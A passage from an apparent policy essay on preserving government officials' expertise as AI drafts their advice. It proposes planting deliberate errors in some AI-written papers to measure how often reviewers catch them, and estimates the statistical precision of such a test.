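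The second result is more relevant because policy analysis is nearly all thinking. It suggests that short exercises in the mechanics of analysis, such as building a spreadsheet, would miss the skills most at risk. But the experiment did not compare pilots with and without extra manual practice, so it is weak evidence that such practice works.

The last two measures in the table do little for officials' knowledge of policy. Officials learn nothing from comparing two models' answers unless they investigate the differences. Public teams that build tools, such as those behind Britain's Redbox and Singapore's Pair Chat, keep engineers in government who know where the models fail and can change suppliers. These teams help the government buy AI well, but they don't add to its expertise in subjects such as health economics. They also still depend partly on companies. The US government's own SweetREX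 ran mainly on Google's Gemini, and British officials moved from Redbox to commercial products.

### Planting errors in the advice

A planted-error test would directly measure whether officials can judge advice. Airports already use a version of it, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage and records whether screeners notice them. In a ministry, a small team could add errors to some AI-written papers before reviewers saw them, then remove the errors before the papers reached the minister. The team would also have to count how often reviewers objected to sound papers.

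Suppose a department reviews 200 AI-written papers a year and four of them (2%) contain a serious mistake. If the department plants errors in 20 others, 24 papers (12%) will contain errors. That increase alone might keep reviewers more alert, since people tend to miss more errors when a system is almost always right.

One department would get only a rough score each year. If reviewers caught 12 of the 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Five years of results, or one year from five similar departments, would narrow the range to 50–70%. A department could detect a collapse in its staff's judgement fairly soon, but might take years to confirm a gradual decline.

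The choice of errors matters more than their number. Wrong sums and invented citations are easy to plant, but they test carefulness more than expertise. A better test would remove the discussion of nurses from the hospital paper, or use a real study from a country whose hospitals work differently. The team could also use past papers whose forecasts failed for reasons now known.

Writing such errors, and confirming that they are errors, requires someone who knows the subject well. A department that has already lost its economists would have to borrow testers from a university or an audit office. Departments would find it easier to write the first set of flawed papers before adopting AI, while their experienced staff are still there.
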